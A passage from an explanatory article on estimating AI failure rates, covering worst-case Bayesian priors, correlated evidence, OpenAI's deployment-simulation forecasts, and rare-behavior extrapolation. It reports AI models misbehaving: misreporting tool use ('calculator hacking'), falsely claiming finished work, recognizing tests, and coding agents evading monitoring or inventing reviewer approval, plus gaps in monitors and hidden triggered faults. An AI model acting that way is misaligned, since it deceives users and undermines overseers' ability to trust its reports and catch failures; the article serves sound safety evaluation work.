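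In the second example, confidence levels off instead. A fault-free system passes any number of runs with certainty, so θ no longer shrinks as the record grows. After enough runs, only two explanations remain: either the system has no faults, or it is a bad system with perfectly correlated runs. The limit is

θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ] = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.875

Since b is tiny, the final odds are θ to φ, or 7 to 1. To reach 95% confidence with any record, the assessor would need θ to be at least 19 times φ, which here means a φ below about 3.7%. If φ were 30% or more, confidence would stay at about 70% however much testing was done. Confidence can also reach a ceiling when an assessor carries over an earlier record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) found that worst-case confidence leveled off at a value that depended on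 prior beliefs, however long the old record was.

High confidence levels are especially sensitive to φ. After 100,000 clean runs of a system that might have a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ but could not be fault-free, the 99% upper bound was 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ under independence. With a φ of only 0.35%, Salako and Zhao report a bound of 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

The skeptic's extreme prior may account for some of this loss of confidence, because it places all the good systems at exactly ε when some would presumably be better. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, instead gave the assessor a complete, smooth prior for the failure rate and let the skeptic choose only how the correlation is distributed. They proved that worst-case confidence still falls to zero for any φ above zero, though the fall can be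 much slower. With one of their priors, which has an average failure rate of 10⁻⁴, and a φ of 5%, confidence would still be about 17% after a million clean runs, compared with less than 0.1% in the first example.

The skeptic's other choice, to make all the correlated systems in the worst-case prior bad ones, matters more. If an assessor thought perfect correlation equally likely in good and bad systems, then in the first example confidence would rise and later fall back to its starting value of 75%. That seems more natural, since a record in which every run repeats the first should leave an assessor's beliefs almost unchanged. So confidence falls to zero because of the worst-case prior, but it stays short of certainty under either prior.

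An assessor can stop the fall in confidence by ruling out very strong correlation, without having to prove independence. If λ is at most L, a bad system would fail after a success at a rate of at least about (1 − L)b. As long as that rate is higher than ε, a long clean record eventually favors the good system. In the first example, b is ten times ε, so the assessor would have to rule out λ values of 0.9 and above.

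### Why one failure can be better than none

Salako and Zhao's third example is self-driving cars. They assume that the fatality rate cannot be zero, because even perfect software cannot prevent every burst tire. The required bound is 10⁻⁸ per mile, the target is 10⁻¹⁰, and the lowest possible rate is 10⁻¹⁵. They found that a record with a few failures can support more confidence than a record with none.

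The reason is that an isolated failure, with successes before and after it, cannot happen when λ is 1, because perfectly correlated runs either all succeed or all fail. In the Klotz model, the probability of a record with one isolated failure is

x(1 − λ)²(1 − q)ⁿ⁻³

which is zero when λ is 1. The skeptic therefore has to give up the explanation that no clean record could weaken, and choose a λ below 1.

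The table shows worst-case confidence in the 10⁻⁸ bound if the assessor begins 90% confident that the cars meet the target and φ is 1%. Both percentages are invented.

| Miles driven | No failures | One isolated failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 97% | 14% |
| 50 billion | 38% | 81% |
| 100 billion | 0.4% | 94% |
| 200 billion | almost 0 | 1% |

At 10 billion miles, the record with no failures is far better than the one with a failure. The failure becomes an advantage only later, when the clean record starts to look too good. Additional failures take more driving to offset, and consecutive failures take even more because they suggest correlation.

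The last row of the table suggests that a failure only delays the fall in confidence, whereas Salako and Zhao conclude that after a few failures, confidence can eventually approach certainty. The skeptic can choose a λ closer to 1 as the record grows longer. The probability that a bad system produces one isolated failure then shrinks only in proportion to 1/n², while for a good system with rate ε it shrinks exponentially. Confidence would approach certainty if the skeptic had to keep to one λ that was not too close to 1.

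How much a failure raises confidence also depends on the worst-case prior. Suppose again that correlation, where it exists, is perfect and equally likely in good and bad systems. At 100 billion miles, confidence would then be about 90% with no failures and nearly 100% with one, rather than 0.4% and 94%. But if φ were as large as θ, a single failure would reduce confidence to zero, however many successes followed. The skeptic could claim that every good system has perfectly correlated runs, so no good system could have produced the record.

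The assessor benefits from evidence that failures can occur in the conditions on record and that somebody would notice them. A severe failure could provide this evidence but is still undesirable, and there are safer sources, such as deliberately planted failures. Recorded minor failures also help, to the extent that they have the same causes as severe ones.

### Whether worst-case priors are too pessimistic

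Nobody believes that a system's failure rate is either exactly 10⁻⁵ or just above 10⁻⁴. The skeptic also chooses the prior after seeing how long the record is, whereas a real assessor has to form beliefs beforehand. Bishop and colleagues conceded part of this objection. Under their original method, an expert who starts with a belief about a rate of 0.0005 can never claim a lower rate, even after a billion successes. They thought most real experts would take that many successes as evidence of a much lower rate.

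Defenders of the method reply that a worst-case prior doesn't describe anyone's actual beliefs. Salako and Muhammad explain in their 2026 paper that it represents beliefs an assessor could have held without contradicting the stated evidence, rather than beliefs the assessor should hold. If such beliefs lead to an alarming conclusion, the stated evidence is too weak to rule that conclusion out. An assessor who finds the result absurd must have some further reason, and can add it to the calculation.

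Further prior beliefs can be hard to state. Bishop and colleagues suggested specifying a second point on the prior, such as a small probability that the rate is below 10⁻⁶, but noted that people are very poor at estimating such extreme probabilities. They thought experts would be more comfortable giving a probability that a simple system has no faults.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the general solution for any number of such beliefs. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and assigns a probability to each. The worst-case prior concentrates each probability at a single point, usually at one end of its interval. As the intervals get narrower, fewer priors fit the stated probabilities, and the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a complete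 prior.

An assessor who specifies a prior only by its probabilities on a few intervals may need many more demands without a failure than one who specifies it fully. Salako and Muhammad considered an assessor who wants about 99% confidence that a system will handle its next 46 demands. A prior that spreads belief evenly over all failure rates requires 4,602 demands without a failure. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The worst prior consistent with those probabilities requires 46,861. About nine-tenths of the larger requirement therefore comes from not committing to the exact shape of the prior.

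After one failure, the required totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320 demands. If the assessor had used only two intervals, no number of later successes would have been enough. The skeptic could have put all of the lower interval's probability on a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out, and the rest on rates arbitrarily close to 1. Salako and Muhammad argue that dismissing this result as too conservative is misguided, because it only reflects how little the assessor has claimed to know.

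The reply is convincing if a regulator is deciding whether a developer has proved its case, but less so if someone wants to estimate the actual risk. A worst-case confidence of 0.03% after a million clean runs means that the developer's stated beliefs and the record together cannot rule out a bad system, not that the system is almost certainly bad. A worst-case prior avoids specifying how plausible the bad explanation is, but an assessor has to specify this to estimate the risk.

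The method may not be cautious enough in some ways. Its guarantee covers only one question at a time. Zhao and colleagues showed that using the worst prior for one question to answer another can give an overoptimistic result. For example, the prior that gives the least confidence in a bound is not the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. The guarantee also fails if the statistical model leaves out something important, such as the type of each failure. In a 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad combined two types of failure with doubt about independence and again found that confidence in a clean record first rose and then fell to zero.

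### Applying the method to AI models

The reactor example, in which confidence levels off at a high level, doesn't fit most AI models. Zhao and colleagues state that AI systems fail in operation, and nobody can inspect a language model's weights and conclude that it contains no faults. A model that chooses its words partly at random may also give some tiny probability to almost any harmful response. The assessor should normally use a target above zero, and then a long clean record can eventually lower worst-case confidence. The main exception is a failure that the product has no means of causing. Its rate is zero, which the assessor knows from how the product works rather than from its record.

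A second difficulty is that the Klotz model describes runs that happen one after another, but copies of an AI model work at the same time. Ordering conversations by time would make λ describe the wrong relationship, because conversations that begin a second apart may have nothing in common, while two uses of the same template may be months apart. For events that affect every copy, an assessor could treat each day of service as one run, and λ would then describe whether trouble on one day tends to continue on the next. The latest version in the running example would have about 91 such runs. This approach still requires a constant daily failure rate, which is doubtful while use is growing or the provider is changing the model.

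The result for perfect correlation carries over more easily to simultaneous copies because it doesn't depend on order. If all the conversations would have had the same outcome, the chance of a clean record is 1 − b, whether they took place one after another or all at once. A hidden fault whose trigger never occurred during the year would have much the same effect. But intermediate values of λ have no clear meaning for simultaneous copies.

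Suppose tests and other evidence make the assessor in the running example 75% confident that the model's failure rate in high-stakes use is at most 0.3%. The count of 96 effective conversations is already adjusted for known clusters, so φ is the chance that these conversations are perfectly correlated in some way the assessor has missed.

| φ | 95% upper bound on the high-stakes failure rate |
|---|---|
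| 0 | 2.2% |
| 1% | 2.6% |
| 3% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 41% |
| 10% | over 50% |

The first two bounds are tighter than the 3.1% from the rule of three because the assessor also uses the prior belief. The bound becomes useless as the doubt about correlation rises from 3% to 5%. At 5%, that doubt equals the entire allowance for error, and only an extremely high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely for a perfectly correlated system.

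More conversations would not solve the problem. With a φ of 10%, worst-case confidence that the failure rate is below 3.1% is about 84%, but it would fall to about 30% if the record were ten times as long and still clean. To claim the 3.1% bound with 95% confidence from the existing record, the assessor would need to reduce φ to about 1.9%. That takes a different kind of evidence, such as evidence that the conversations covered varied conditions, that the monitoring catches planted failures, and that the model behaves safely in tests of events that did not occur during the year.

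## Measuring common failures and forecasting rare ones from real traffic

A large volume of real use is much better evidence about failures that happen often enough to be counted. If a sample of independent conversations contains k cases of a failure, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√k of the rate. With 100 cases, the estimate is usually within about 20% of the true rate. Developers can also use past conversations to estimate these rates for a new model before releasing it.

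### Replaying conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for doing this, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
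2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior, and have an AI grader count how often it occurs. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, including hateful content, lies about tool results, and false claims to have finished work. In their main test, they forecast GPT-5.4's behavior by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. They improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but finalized the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

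The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the coding product Codex, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The forecasts therefore mostly describe ordinary chat. Much of the high-stakes use is probably in the excluded traffic, because that is where businesses connect models to their own records and systems.

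### How close the forecasts came

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
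|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low, the largest error among the 20 forecasts. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a figure about three times too low.

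Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that rates would not change. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better where the real rate changed substantially, which is where a forecast is most useful. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

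A developer does not know in advance which rates will change, and a forecast of no change can never warn of one. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got seven right. The simulation is therefore more useful for warning developers than its overall tie suggests, but it is not dependable. For example, it predicted that calculator hacking would fall by more than 80%, but the rate tripled.

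To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference from its real rates then had to come from the simulation rather than from a change in what people asked. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspected the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the system serving real users, and said they had since fixed this.

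Changes in what people asked had only a small effect, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge a new version by replaying its predecessor's traffic. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did much the same job, and Williams and colleagues warned against assuming that the method would work as well for a new model that could suddenly do far more.

Another of their results casts doubt on the constant failure rate that the rule of three assumes. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks, so users did not necessarily cause the variation. Either way, a single rate for a year of use is an average over periods that may have differed considerably.

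### Whether the model can recognize a test

A model can easily recognize most conventional tests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. In each of six groups of conventional tests, the copies correctly labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. They also labeled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. They labeled almost the same share of simulated conversations, 5.12%, as tests.

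Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested while working. When GPT-5.2 was tested for scheming, its written reasoning included a remark about probably being in an alignment test 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in simulated ones.

This removes much of the doubt about whether a model behaved well only because it was being tested. The problem has become more serious with newer models. Apollo Research found so much awareness of testing in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it did not consider the model's low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence either way, according to the newsletter Transformer.

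The comparison leaves a gap because the earlier replies in the simulated conversations were written by GPT-5.2 in its own style. In an actual forecast, the new model continues a conversation that an older model began, and it might notice the change in style. A model that waits for a rare opportunity could also pass a replay without recognizing it as a test, because the replayed conversations offered no such opportunity.

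### Replaying the work of agents

Agent sessions are harder to replay because each step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk causing the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the response to each tool call.

They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A third model received a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. After these additions, the third model chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would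 produce.

OpenAI used this kind of replay before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A monitor rated each result for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 4. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports level 3 in 0.01% of cases, the same rate as for GPT-5.4, and no cases of level 4.

The system card also reports a test of how well the monitor detects kinds of misbehavior that nobody had thought of. OpenAI simulated these by removing one category at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the level 3 cases a rating of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Staff mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed more than half of the serious cases of an unfamiliar kind.

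OpenAI ran a simulation for GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a run of that size contained no severe failures, and the tasks were independent, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound on the severe failure rate of about one in 18,000 tasks. If a monitor caught only half of severe failures and flagged none, the bound would be about one in 9,000.

### What outsiders can measure with public conversations

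Only the developer can replay its private traffic, but anyone can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the results with OpenAI's private figures.

The forecasts for three recent models were off by an average factor of about three, and for all five models 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11. This is surprisingly good, since the conversations were two to three years old and about two-thirds of them had at most two user messages. The replay also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real rate.

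The method worked much less well for agents. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents' work as in the others. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning, but when Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers, and an OpenAI model judged the replies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two sets of scores ranked them in nearly the same order. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about high-stakes behavior, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up.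 Sheahan and Carroll could not tell which, so the agreement is weak support for using everyday chat to judge high-stakes safety. The OpenAI judge may also have favored OpenAI's models.

Outsiders can study agents through public records of real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from the research organization Transluce. In some severe cases, agents added unreviewed code to a live product or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained severe evasion of monitoring or review, and 1.8% contained severe overstatement of success. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%.

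The rate of severe misbehavior by coding agents was about 20 times as high in one group of users as in another. This gap is more informative than either rate, because it shows that neither group's record would have been a good guide to the other's. The sessions also can't show which models are safer, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

### How rare a failure a sample can reveal

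A failure with probability p per conversation has a chance of about 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ of appearing at least once in n independent conversations, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. A failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations, or one in 33,000, has a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000, while one that occurs once in 10 million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

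| Failure rate | Chance of a case in 100,000 | Chance of a case in 1 million | Chance of a case in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 33,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 256 million | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |

The last row is the running example's upper bound after correcting for related conversations. If a model failed at this rate, a developer who replayed 10 million conversations with it would most likely see no failures.

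One case may also be too few to recognize a new problem. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would reliably find a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any that were common enough to matter. With a sample of 700,000, they could rule out only kinds with a rate of at least 0.00286%, which would appear 20 times on average. That is almost the same rate as in the first row of the table, but it took seven times as many conversations because they required ten cases instead of one.

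### Replaying more of the high-stakes conversations

Random sampling wastes most of the effort on conversations where a severe failure is impossible. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the traffic into groups, sampling the important groups more heavily, and weighting each group's failure rate by its share of real traffic.

In the running example, one conversation in 100,000 is high-stakes, so a random sample of 1 million would include about ten. The developer could instead replay all 100,000 high-stakes conversations from the past year, together with 900,000 others. Suppose the new model fails severely in 20 of the high-stakes conversations and in none of the rest. The failure rate is then one in 5,000 for high-stakes conversations and one in 500 million overall. A random sample of the same size would have had about a 0.2% chance of including a failure.

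Even with no failures, the replay would give a tighter bound than the operating record. The 100,000 conversations count as about 7,700 independent ones. The developer can grade every reply instead of a tenth of them, and a grader that catches half of severe failures reduces the 7,700 to 3,850. The 95% upper bound on the severe failure rate is then 3/3,850, or about one in 1,280. The latest version's own three-month record gave a bound of 3.1%, which is 40 times as high. Grading every reply accounts for a factor of ten, and replaying conversations from all four versions accounts for the other factor of four.

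For this improvement, the developer must have the right to replay the conversations, and the failure must be visible in a single reply. The classifier must also find the high-stakes conversations, because any it misses stay in the large group of ordinary conversations, of which the developer replays fewer than one in 10,000. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a future extension of their method, so its accuracy in practice is still unknown.

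### Extending a trend to rarer failures

A single reply shows only whether the model failed that time, but repeated replies to the same query can also show how likely it is to fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behavior the query's elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses on the first try may still produce harmful instructions once in 10,000 tries.

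Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger collection of queries will tend to include a worse one. How much worse is fairly predictable, because for many distributions the share of values above a high threshold falls by roughly a constant factor each time the threshold rises by a fixed step. This result comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums.

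Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, the result implies that for large n

Q(n) ≈ a log n + b

for some constants a and b. They test a few hundred or a thousand queries, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

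Every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is 1.5. The table continues the pattern.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Expected elicitation probability of the worst query |
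|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |

So a developer that saw no harmful replies in its test could still predict that a million queries would include one that produces a harmful reply about 6.5% of the time. Many small probabilities can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

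Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using queries written by another model. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, so the longest forecasts covered almost three orders of magnitude. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores underestimated the true value 72% of the time.

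The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. To save computing time, most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, though many other sentences would have been just as harmful. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

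### Measuring very small probabilities

Sampling whole replies is expensive when harmful ones are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activity as it writes, draw replies from that version, and give each reply a weight equal to how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of reply x under the original and the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

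(1/k) Σ h(x) P(x)/Q(x)

For example, suppose the original model replies harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version half the time. A sample of 500 replies from the original has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones, while 500 from the unsafe version would contain about 250. If the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those 250, its estimated rate of harmful replies is 250/(500 × 5,000), which equals the true rate of 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues found that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition.

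They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model reword harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the chance rose to 19% with the most harmful rewording. A developer that had tested only the original question, even thousands of times, would have considered it safe.

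Estimates from many queries gave better forecasts. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst results among 70% of the reworded questions using the other 30%. This test was much easier than forecasting a real release, because the predicted group was only about twice as large as the first and contained the same kind of question.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most leading models. Angell and colleagues tried it on small open models answering single questions, and relied on an AI judge that can make mistakes. Its estimate can be too low if the original model has a rare way of failing that the unsafe version hardly ever produces.

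### Where extrapolation fails

Extrapolation is most reliable when the rare failure is a more extreme case of something already in the sample. For example, if many versions of a dangerous request have a small chance of getting past a model's refusals, and some have a larger chance than others, it is reasonable to expect a few even more effective versions among millions of requests. The forecast should also not extend much further than the method has been tested. Going from a million replayed conversations to 10 billion extrapolates by four orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues believe their method could extrapolate further than they tested, but checking this would take millions or billions of queries.

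A failure with a separate cause need not follow the trend. Extending the table above gives a forecast elicitation probability of about 16% for the worst of 10 million queries. Suppose the model also has a hidden fault, and one query in 10 million contains a combination of words that triggers it every time. The developer's 1,000 test queries would almost certainly not include that combination. The ten highest scores, and therefore the forecast, would be the same with or without the fault, even though the true value for the worst query could be 100%.

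Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and the later ones from the same source and varied only the number, so they did not study changes in the kind of query. They acknowledged that real attackers may adapt to a model and that users may put it to new uses. Either could raise the failure rate with no sign of it in the old data.

Replaying old conversations can reveal a new fault in a model if ordinary requests trigger it, but not if the fault appears only in situations missing from the old traffic, however much of it is replayed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that replaying older conversations would have exposed it before release. That is encouraging, but it is a single example of a fairly common behavior. The first customers to give a model control of laboratory equipment will create conversations unlike any in the record.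 For such cases, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests and targeted analysis of rare risks, which can cover situations that users have not yet created.
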